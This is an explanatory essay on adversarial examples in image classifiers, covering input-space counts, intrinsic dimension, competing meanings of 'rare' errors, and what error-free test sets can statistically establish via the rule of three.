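# What Tests on Sampled Images Can Show About How Rare Adversarial Errors Are

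## How many images there are and how many have been tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for it, such as "panda" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure runs them on labelled pictures and adjusts millions of internal numbers until their labels are mostly correct. Developers don't write rules for telling pandas from trucks, so they can't find a network's likely mistakes by reading its rules. Instead, they run the finished network on thousands of pictures that weren't used in training and count the mistakes.

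The images that people have tested or seen are a tiny share of those that could exist. Researchers often infer from such a small share that errors of a certain kind are rare, because none appeared in their tests. People reason the same way about eyesight. Hardly anyone remembers mistaking one animal for another because of a change too faint to notice, so people conclude that the human eye almost never makes that mistake.

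### One altered panda

The input space of a classifier is the set of all images of a given size. In the usual formal setup, described in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), a classifier is a function from the input space to a set of labels, and images and their correct labels are drawn from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. For photographs, this is the natural-image distribution, which describes how likely pandas, kitchens and road signs are to turn up in ordinary use. Nobody can write those probabilities down, so developers work from samples. A test set is one such sample, a fixed collection of labelled images that they treat as a random draw.

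An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, though the correct label has not changed. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, labelled correctly. For every number in the picture, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error score, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

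The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to an image, and it defines what counts as a "small" change. Researchers mostly measure the change in one of two ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, however many values change. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand such changes, sets the budgets that much of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, it allows an L-infinity change of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale, or an L2 change of 0.5. The L2 budget would let one value change by half its range, or every value change by a little over two steps. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the L-infinity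 budget is 4/255.

The same benchmark also shows how wrong an inference from a clean test can be. An ordinary network, with no special training against adversarial examples, correctly labeled 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and colleagues then searched around each image for an error within the L2 budget of 0.5. The share of images that the network labeled correctly and for which the search found no error was 0.00%.

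### Counting the images

A digital colour picture stores three whole numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each number can take 256 values. A 32×32 picture therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each can vary independently, so there are 256^3,072 possible pictures, or about 10^7,398. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman round this to 10^7,400 in *80 million tiny images*.

Pictures of that size are detailed enough for people to recognise many scenes. Torralba and colleagues asked six people to sort scenes into 15 categories, such as kitchen, coast and highway, at several resolutions. At 32×32 in colour, their performance dropped by only 7% compared with full resolution. Still, most classifiers for real photographs take larger inputs. A common size is 224×224, which means 150,528 values and about 10^362,507 possible images.

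Few people care about errors on every conceivable picture, so a fairer count includes only the images within a perturbation budget of one photograph. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value can stay the same or move by up to eight steps in either direction, which gives 17 options. One CIFAR-10 image therefore has at most 17^3072, or about 10^3,780, images within the budget. This is an upper limit because values near the top or bottom of the scale have less room to move. A completely black image of the same size has only nine options per value, which gives about 10^2,931 images. For a 224×224 photograph with the ImageNet budget of 4/255, the upper limit is about 10^143,640. Even if each of the photograph's 150,528 values must move up or down by exactly one step, there are 2^150528, or about 10^45,313, possible results. Goodfellow et al. deliberately chose one such change to make a model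 classify a panda as a gibbon.

Each of these neighbourhoods contains a huge number of images but makes up a tiny fraction of the input space. The one around a CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, contains 10^3,780 images, which is one part in 10^3,618 of the space.

The test sets are small by comparison. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The ImageNet validation set, which researchers usually use as its test set, has 50,000. Croce and colleagues found that searching around every one of these would take too much computation, so they drew 5,000 at random and fixed them as RobustBench's ImageNet set. A search around the CIFAR-10 test images for one network took them 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. The field has not since moved to a much larger benchmark. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized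 benchmark of its kind.

Human experience is much larger, but the difference is negligible on this scale. Torralba and colleagues estimate that a person sees about 10^11 frames in a hundred years, at 30 frames a second. At the slower rate used in course slides from Brown University, three images a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person sees about 630 million images in the first ten years of life. For everyone who has ever lived, roughly 106 billion people at 60 years each, the slides give a total of about 4 × 10^20. The frame rate is debatable, and so is whether two successive glances at the same wall count as two images, but a total ten or a thousand times larger or smaller would not change the conclusion.

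| What is counted | Number of images |
|---|---|
| All 32×32 colour images | about 10^7,398 |
| All 224×224 colour images | about 10^362,507 |
| Within 8/255 of one CIFAR-10 image | up to 10^3,780 |
| Within 4/255 of one 224×224 image | up to 10^143,640 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 |
| ImageNet images in RobustBench | 5,000 |
| Seen by one person in 100 years | about 10^11 |
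| Seen by everyone who has ever lived | about 4 × 10^20 |

The CIFAR-10 test set makes up about one part in 10^7,394 of its input space. Even if there were a separate test image for every photon in the universe (10^88, according to the Brown slides), the tested share would be only one part in 10^7,310.

### Why most of the input space is noise

Almost none of those 10^7,398 images is a picture of anything. In a Berkeley lecture, *Generative Models of Images*, Efros (2025) asks students what a uniform random sample of all 100×100 images would look like. It would look like the static on an untuned television. Ruderman (1994) made the same point with images generated at random on a computer, and called everyday images "a very sparse subset" of the possible ones.

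The reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, since a wall, a cheek or a patch of sky covers many of them at once. A uniform draw from the input space has no such tendency, because it picks each of the 3,072 values independently from 256 levels. A 32×32 image can be divided into 1,536 side-by-side pairs of values, 512 in each of the three colours. In a uniform draw, the two values in a pair are within 16 levels of each other about one time in eight, and the chance that this holds for at least half of the pairs in the same image is roughly 1 in 10^278. Any photograph with a reasonable amount of smooth surface meets this condition, but so do about 10^7,120 other images, and nearly all of those are just slightly blotchier noise.

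Nobody can count the pictures that look like photographs, but a model that assigns a probability to every image gives a rough idea. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained such a model on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64. The more probable an image is under such a model, the fewer bits it takes to encode. Noise takes 8 bits per value, and the photographs took 3.36 on average. A 64×64 picture has 12,288 values, so the average photograph takes about 41,300 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among some 10^12,429 pictures. There are 10^29,592 possible images at that size. On this estimate, natural images are about one in 10^17,000 of the possible images, yet they outnumber the images a person could look at by more than twelve thousand orders of magnitude. The count is crude, because a better model would need fewer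 bits and because it relies on an average, while Guth and colleagues found that probability varies a great deal from one photograph to another.

### How many directions natural images vary in

Another way to describe how little of the space photographs fill is by their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to describe them. A photograph of a face changes as the head turns, the light moves or the camera comes closer, and each of these is one variable. There are many such variables, but there may be far fewer of them than pixel values.

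Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of dimensions, d, from distances between images. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2^d. The researchers measured the distances from each image to its k nearest neighbours and found the value of d that best explains how those distances grow. Depending on k, they got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528.

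If those figures are right, natural images form something like a crumpled sheet with no thickness in the input space. The sheet has no volume, so an image made of randomly drawn pixels would never land on it.

There is good reason to think these figures are too low, partly because of Pope and colleagues' own checks. They used an image generator with 128 input numbers and froze all but a chosen few, so that the dimension of the resulting pictures could not exceed the number left free. With ten free numbers, the estimates for pictures of one dog breed settled near ten. With 64 they levelled off at about 32, and with all 128 they stayed there, though the true dimension may itself be below 128. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images along 256 independent directions, which makes the true dimension at least 256, and the method returned values between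 20 and 28. They had expected an underestimate, because the noise was a small part of the variation and there were too few images. Estimates for real photographs could be too low for the same reasons, since photographs may also vary by small amounts in many directions and the images are again few. Other estimators that they tried on CIFAR-10 gave values from 7 to 96.

Later methods mostly give higher estimates. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. When the noise is slight, the model's correction points straight back towards the sheet of natural images. Collecting many such corrections around one image shows which directions lead off the sheet, and the number of remaining directions is the sheet's dimension. For MNIST,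 a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The neighbour-distance method of Pope and colleagues had given 7 to 13 for MNIST as a whole. Guth and colleagues doubt that a single number exists, because in their model the dimension around an image depends heavily on what the image shows. In March 2026, *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* still described direct estimation for natural images as difficult and used synthetic pictures instead.

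Photographs seem to vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, but how many is uncertain. Even the lowest estimate for ImageNet, 26 directions, leaves too many photographs to test exhaustively. The validation set has 50,000 images, while testing just one image for each combination of "high" and "low" along 26 directions would take 2^26 images, about 67 million. With 43 directions, it would take nearly nine trillion.

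### The puzzle of the small fraction

AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, a tutorial for hackers interested in data science, considers only the smallest possible changes to one MNIST digit, made by flipping or not flipping the last bit of each of its 784 pixels. This gives 2^784 images, about 10^236, and the tutorial concludes that there is "no way to test even a decent fraction of these". The calculation is correct, but a test that covers almost none of the input space can still provide information about how often a classifier errs.

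A sample can give a precise estimate even when it covers a tiny share of the population. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen adults in a country of 250 million reaches one in 250,000, and the result will usually fall within about three percentage points of a full count. The poll would be almost as precise in a country a million times larger, because precision depends on how many people the pollster draws and how, and hardly at all on their share of the population. A test of 10,000 images seems large by that standard, but the test that found a CIFAR-10 network to be right 94.78% of the time did not reveal that the network had an error close to every image it got right.

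## Five meanings of "rare"

That network's errors are fairly rare by one count and everywhere by another. "Rare" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Let X be the input space, E the error set of a classifier, P the distribution of natural images, and B(x) the set of images within the perturbation budget of an image x.

Errors are *improbable* when P(E), the probability that a picture from ordinary use is an error, is low. A test set estimates this probability.

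Errors are *small in volume* when |E|/|X| is low. This ratio counts every possible image equally, so it mostly measures errors on noise. Noise has no correct label, but a CIFAR-10 network must still assign it one of ten classes. Researchers usually count a noise image as an error if the network assigns some class a high probability, so the ratio depends on the threshold they choose.

Errors are *locally sparse* around an image x when |E ∩ B(x)|/|B(x)| is low, meaning that few small changes to x cause an error. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares networks by probabilistic robustness, the probability that the label stays correct after a random change. This equals one minus the local share of errors if all changes are equally likely. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that testing a finite number of random changes cannot verify that this share is below a chosen limit.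 Such tests can only show that the share is probably below it.

Errors are *remote* when few natural images x have any error in B(x). An image with one error in B(x) counts the same as an image with many. Robust accuracy is the usual measure.

Errors are *hard to find* when a searcher needs a lot of time or computation to find one. This depends on the searcher as well as the classifier. Someone who can read a network's internal numbers can find errors much more easily than someone who can only submit images and see the labels.

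### Rare, and close to every image

A made-up classifier shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose it labels every 32×32 picture correctly, except when the picture's 3,072 values add up to a multiple of 3,000. About one in 3,000 photographs is then an error, and the rate is about the same for noise images. If a tester changes each value of a photograph at random by up to eight steps, the chance of hitting an error ranges from about one in 700 to less than one in a billion, depending on how far the total was from a multiple of 3,000. Yet every picture is close to an error, because changing some of its values by one step each, all in the same direction, brings the total to a multiple of 3,000. Anyone who knows the rule can work out how many values to change by adding them up.

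Suppose someone randomly marks one in every 10^2,900 images as an error. No test would ever find one. But the smallest neighbourhood in the input space, around a completely black image, contains about 10^2,931 images at a budget of 8/255, so about 10^31 of them are errors. Every image therefore has errors nearby, but nobody could find any of them without the list of marks.

Real networks can also have errors that are locally sparse without being remote. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first described adversarial examples, compared random and deliberately chosen changes to handwritten digits. Random noise caused no errors on some of the networks, while smaller, chosen changes caused an error on every image.

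### The rational-number analogy

To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so test sets rarely contain them. They also proposed that these examples are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so almost every test image has one close to it.

The rational numbers are the fractions, such as 1/2 or 355/113. They are dense, meaning that every stretch of the number line, however short, contains infinitely many of them. Yet together they take up no length. All the fractions can be arranged in one endless list. An interval of length 0.05 can cover the first, one of length 0.025 the second, and so on, halving each time. These intervals cover every fraction, and their total length is at most 0.1. Starting with a short enough interval makes the total as small as one likes, so a number drawn at random from a segment of the line is almost certain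 not to be a fraction.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the analogy into a classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative and is wrong only on the rational ones. It would score 100% on a random test, even though every number in the test would have errors arbitrarily close to it.

So the combination is possible. Tanay and Griffin wanted to know why a neural network would learn such a strange rule, and how training would create these scattered "pockets" of error. Szegedy and colleagues had only suggested that networks are highly non-linear, meaning that their outputs need not change in proportion to their inputs. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, also thought it would be unusual for a network to learn a boundary anything like the one between rational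 and irrational numbers.

Taken literally, the analogy also conflicts with how these networks calculate, because their outputs change continuously with the input. If a wrong label is clearly ahead at one point, it is still ahead at every point close enough, so the error is surrounded by a small region of other errors. Rational numbers are different, since no interval consists only of them. A looser version of the analogy avoids this conflict by comparing errors to the covering intervals in the proof above, which also come arbitrarily close to every point while taking up very little length. But it still lacks a mechanism.

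Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial errors to a tilted boundary between labels. Photographs vary in relatively few directions, and the boundary extends past them into the rest of the input space. Training only has to place the boundary between the two groups of photographs, so it can leave the boundary tilted and running close to them. A short step straight towards the boundary then crosses it, while a random step almost never does, because very few directions in a high-dimensional space point straight at it. This explanation doesn't require pockets, and the boundary can even be flat. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise explains errors that need changes to only a few pixels as a natural result of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions.

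### Regions of error

Experiments on inputs near adversarial examples support the view that these examples form regions rather than isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues took an MNIST image of a 4 and moved it further and further along one adversarial direction. Beyond a certain distance, the classifier mislabeled the image at almost every step. It labeled the image correctly only in a thin band around the original.

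Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, also tested random changes to adversarial images. They made 125 adversarial images for an ImageNet network and 125 for each of two MNIST classifiers. They added random noise to each image a hundred times at each of several strengths, and counted how often the wrong label remained. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before all the copies lost the wrong label. The unaltered images were even more stable. For the ImageNet network, then, a tester who adds mild noise to a photograph will find no errors, but one who adds it to the adversarial version, which looks the same, will find mostly errors.

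In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many directions such a region extends in. They looked for mutually perpendicular changes that each caused an error. If the boundary is flat, changes no larger than k times the distance to the boundary can reach it in at most k² perpendicular directions. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, they found 44 such directions on average for a simple network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. When they mixed the directions at random, the result fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type more common for images, they found only about 15 directions, of which about two transferred. They allowed large changes, up to an L2 distance of 5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of its range.

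The 99% applies to a 44-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional neighbourhood, and that slice has zero volume in the neighbourhood. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the boundaries were much further away in random directions, which is consistent with ordinary noise seldom causing an error. Errors can therefore fill a connected region with dozens of dimensions and still be locally sparse.

### Errors made from noise

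Errors are often easy to produce on images far from any photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that were unrecognisable to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. One was static that a network labelled as a lion. One method they used was evolution, which repeatedly varies the images that score best. Another was gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class.

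Smith and Gal (2018) distinguish these "fooling images" from adversarial examples in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. A fooling image has no meaning and lies far from any real photograph. It is evidence about how much of the input space a network mishandles, but by itself it provides little evidence about inputs near photographs.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that images don't have to be evolved to cause errors. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The same type of network mislabelled only 0.94% of the MNIST test digits. A CIFAR-10 network made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. They concluded that these networks are overwhelmingly likely to process a randomly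 selected input incorrectly, and that they behave reasonably only on a very thin sheet around the training data.

This counts against any view in which errors are thinly scattered through the whole input space. It doesn't count against the claim that errors are improbable in ordinary use, because ordinary use contains almost no pure noise. The 98.35% is also not a share of the input space. The noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so no image file could contain about two-thirds of the values. The result also depended on the classifier. A simple linear classifier erred on 59.8% of the noise, and an RBF network, which gives high probabilities only near patterns it has stored, erred on none.

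The same experiment shows that errors can occupy a small volume and still be easy to find. The CIFAR-10 network labelled none of the noise images as a truck, but when Goodfellow and colleagues changed a noise image by one gradient step towards "truck", the network gave it that label every time. For "airplane", the hardest class, one step worked 24.7% of the time, so a few attempts were enough. They also trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but one gradient step from noise still produced errors.

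Training against adversarial examples did not remove fooling images either. Galloway and colleagues started from noise and took 100 steps of gradient ascent on networks with and without such training. For each of the ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 classes, they obtained images that the networks assigned to that class with 100% confidence. A few of the digits were almost legible.

### Perceptual manifolds

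Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to measure these regions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To find images in this set, they start from uniform noise and use gradient ascent to raise the class's probability above 0.9, keeping all pixel values within the allowed range. They repeat this up to a million times per class and estimate how many dimensions the resulting images vary in.

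*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses the participation ratio as its main measure of dimensionality. The ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction of variation. If three directions have variance 1 and all others have none, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. Adding a fourth direction with variance 0.01 raises it only to about 3.02, which is why the paper describes it as a soft count.

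| Classifier | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's images | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32×32 images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, 224×224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

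The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is the one with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy. Another estimate, based on each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for this network's manifolds and about 20 for photographs. The model CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, so its manifold for a caption is the set of images that score at least 0.6. The manifold for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.8 to save computation.

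Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so networks would classify as cats exponentially many images that people would not, and any picture would be close to one of them. They illustrate this with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d = D. The distance clearly shrinks as d grows, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, far beyond the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

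They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and both held. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension, and gradient ascent had to move a noise image further to reach those manifolds. The squared distance rose from near zero for ordinary networks to about 600 for the most robust. The resulting images all looked like noise for a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. For one with 71.07%, the horse, dog and deer images were recognisable and came from manifolds with participation ratios of only 80 to 140. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

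These are correlations, and one of them may have another explanation. Robust networks usually give only 60–70% probability to CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's manifold but not from an ordinary network's, so some of the shrinkage may reflect lower confidence in general. The researchers also avoided networks with masked gradients, and the ascent failed for two combinations of network and class. A more direct test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds and measure whether they become more robust.

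### Many dimensions, little volume

The inference from dimension to volume is weaker than the correlations, because a set can have nearly as many dimensions as the input space and lie close to most images while filling almost none of its volume. A cube half as wide as the input space in every direction has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only one part in 10^925 of the space. A flat sheet of 3,071 dimensions through the middle of the space has no volume at all, but a random image typically lies only about 0.3 from it, compared with about 23 between two random images.

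An image can have a probability above 0.9 for only one class, so the manifolds of the ten classes don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues' statement that a manifold of 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of the space therefore can't be true of all ten classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth. CLIP's manifolds may be far smaller. Noise images score about 0.25 against a simple caption, well short of the required 0.6, so an ordinary noise image isn't in the manifold even though the manifold's participation ratio is above 135,000.

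The samples are another difficulty because gradient ascent does not sample the manifold evenly. It starts from noise and stops at the manifold's edge. For ordinary networks it hardly has to move, so the samples are still almost the original noise, which has a high participation ratio regardless of the network. According to a formula from Chun and colleagues, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 if each image had 3,072 values, and about 130,800 if each had 150,528. The ratios for the two ordinary networks were about 3,060 and just over 130,000. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same bias in measurements on language models, where evenly spread noise pulls the ratio towards the total number of dimensions.

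For ordinary networks, then, the short distance is better evidence than the dimension. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent towards "truck" from photographs of other things, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. This is evidence that errors are nearby and not hard to find for someone who can follow gradients, but it doesn't establish what share of the input space they occupy.

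The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions for humans comes from photographs in the datasets, but people would also accept many other images as cats, including drawings, negatives and grainy copies. If they accept every image within 8/255 of one cat photograph, the set of images they accept extends in all 3,072 directions and contains up to 10^3,780 images. Including this noise would barely change the participation ratio, because it adds less than 1% to the total variance of the photographs.

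The network would also score about 10 if the researchers sampled its manifold the way they sampled the human one, using photographs of cats that it labels confidently. To make the comparison fair the other way, they would have to start from noise and alter it until a person saw a cat, but they have no gradient of a person's answer to guide the changes.

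## What a test set with no failures establishes

A test set measures "rare" in one of its five meanings, which is how improbable errors are in ordinary use. Networks seldom classify every test image correctly. The CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy made 522 errors on 10,000 images. But developers often care about a particular kind of error, such as misclassifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and a test may well contain no errors of that kind. The observed rate is then zero, even though the true rate is probably higher.

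### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn image causes the error. The probability that none of n independently drawn images causes it is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, a test of 10,000 images finds no errors about once in 22,000 attempts. If p is one in 100,000, it finds none about nine times in ten. A test of this size with no errors is therefore very strong evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

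The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up an error. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that would also depend on how plausible the various rates were before the test.

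A test of 10,000 images without an error gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, and a test of 50,000 gives 0.006%. To lower the bound to one in a billion, a tester would need three billion images without an error, which is 60,000 times the size of the ImageNet validation set. A photo service that processes a billion images a day could pass the 10,000-image test and still make 300,000 errors a day.

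Medicine has the same problem with small trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to apply the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. They credit it to Hanley, who wrote *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* with Lippman-Hand in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from that article. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. The clean record is weak evidence even that the new agent is no worse, since the old agent would also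 cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

### Why the size of the input space does not matter

As with the opinion poll, the size of the population hardly matters. Each random draw hits an error with probability p however many possible images there are, so the formula contains only the error rate and the number of tests. A test of 10,000 images that finds no errors therefore gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, whether the images are 32×32 or 224×224.

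The share of images tested affects the bound on the error rate only when that share is large. Suppose an archive holds exactly 20,000 pictures, and a tester draws half of them at random without repeats and finds no error. At 95% confidence, the archive then contains at most four errors, or 0.02%, slightly below the formula's 0.03%. No test covers anywhere near half of all possible photographs, so the tiny fraction tested is not by itself an objection to a claim that errors are improbable.

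Software engineers have raised a more serious version of the objection. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who compared programs with bridges. A bridge responds continuously to load, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict the rest. A program can behave entirely differently on the next input, so Rushby concluded that there is little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. This is a good reason not to infer that an image is safe because a similar image was, but the zero-failure bound does not depend on that inference. It bounds the overall error rate without identifying which untested images are errors.

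A critic can also write a short program with a fault in a branch that almost no input reaches. Random tests will miss the fault, but this is consistent with the bound, which limits how often users reach the faulty branch and doesn't exclude its existence. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) reports Hamlet and Taylor's argument that no length of failure-free testing can give any confidence that a program has no faults at all. Even if they are right, the same test still supports a limit on how often the program fails.

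### How the bound can fail

How the images got into the test does matter. First, n has to count independent draws. Suppose a test set consists of 10,000 frames from 100 video clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier tends to get a whole clip right or a whole clip wrong. In the extreme case, the test contains only 100 independent draws, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Photographs from the web can have the same problem, since many show the same landmark from the same spot. Böhme describes independence as a common but often unrealistic assumption in applied statistics.

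The test images also have to come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will process in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. A classifier that passed its test on holiday photographs may have to process images affected by rain, glare and dirty lenses when it is used on a car.

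Even when the test images come from the right distribution, the bound applies only to the average error rate over that distribution. Suppose only night-time pictures matter for some purpose, and they make up 1% of the distribution. A test of 10,000 images then contains about 100 of them, and if the network makes no errors, the bound on its error rate at night is 3%. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images for each of its thousand classes, so a network that classifies all 50 pandas correctly could still get about 6% of pandas wrong.

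A test on randomly sampled images can't show how often a network will fail when an adversary chooses the inputs. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, found the same contrast on photographs of house numbers that Szegedy and colleagues had found on handwritten digits. Two networks tolerated random noise best, but under each kind of deliberate change their accuracy fell to zero as the changes grew. A bound from the random-noise test would not have applied to the deliberate changes. What a failed attack can establish is a separate question, because an attack doesn't draw its images at random.

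Wrong labels can also hide errors. If an annotator calls a wolf a husky and the network does too, the error counts as a correct answer. Labels that hide half of all errors at random only double the bound, from 0.03% to 0.06%, but the problem is worse if they always hide one kind of error, because more testing then doesn't help. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) showed that testers can't necessarily be as confident in a bound as they want without very strong assumptions about error detection, and they thought real projects were unlikely to meet those assumptions. This matters more now that computing is cheap. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini write that much longer tests have become feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the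 testing equipment and the means of judging answers can be trusted.

The bound also depends on how the developers used the test set before the final run. A program that simply stores all 10,000 test images with their labels will pass perfectly and may be wrong about every other image. Few developers do that, but choosing the best of many networks by their test results has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.05%, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 0.7% chance of making no errors on 10,000 images, so about seven will pass without an error. The bound of 0.03% is false for all seven, and the team will probably release one of them.

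Repairing a network after a failure and running the same test again causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures.

Finally, the tester has to define the error before looking at the results. With a thousand classes, there are 999,000 ways to mistake one class for another. A test of 50,000 images can reveal at most 50,000 of them, so at least 949,000 will be absent from the results, however bad the network is. Picking one of these afterwards does not show that it is rare, because some of them will be absent only by luck.

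A tester who lists all 999,000 kinds in advance can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of being misled equally among them. This raises the bound for each kind from 3/n to 16.8/n, or from 0.006% to 0.034%, a fairly small increase for covering so many kinds. A vague category, such as "mistakes that no sensible person would make", is much harder to correct for. If the tester decides after each failure whether it belongs in the category, the count can stay at zero no matter how many failures occur.

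### Demonstrating very high reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors faced the limits of tests without failures long before image classifiers were widely used. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a requirement that a flight system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A digital flight controller typically processes about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the permitted failure rate per input is about 2.8 × 10^−15. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 10^15 inputs without a failure to show that the system meets this rate. At ten inputs a second, that would take 3.4 million years.

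Butler and Finelli use a more lenient measure, the average time until the first failure of a system that only just meets the requirement. This time is 1.1 million years for one copy of the system and 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

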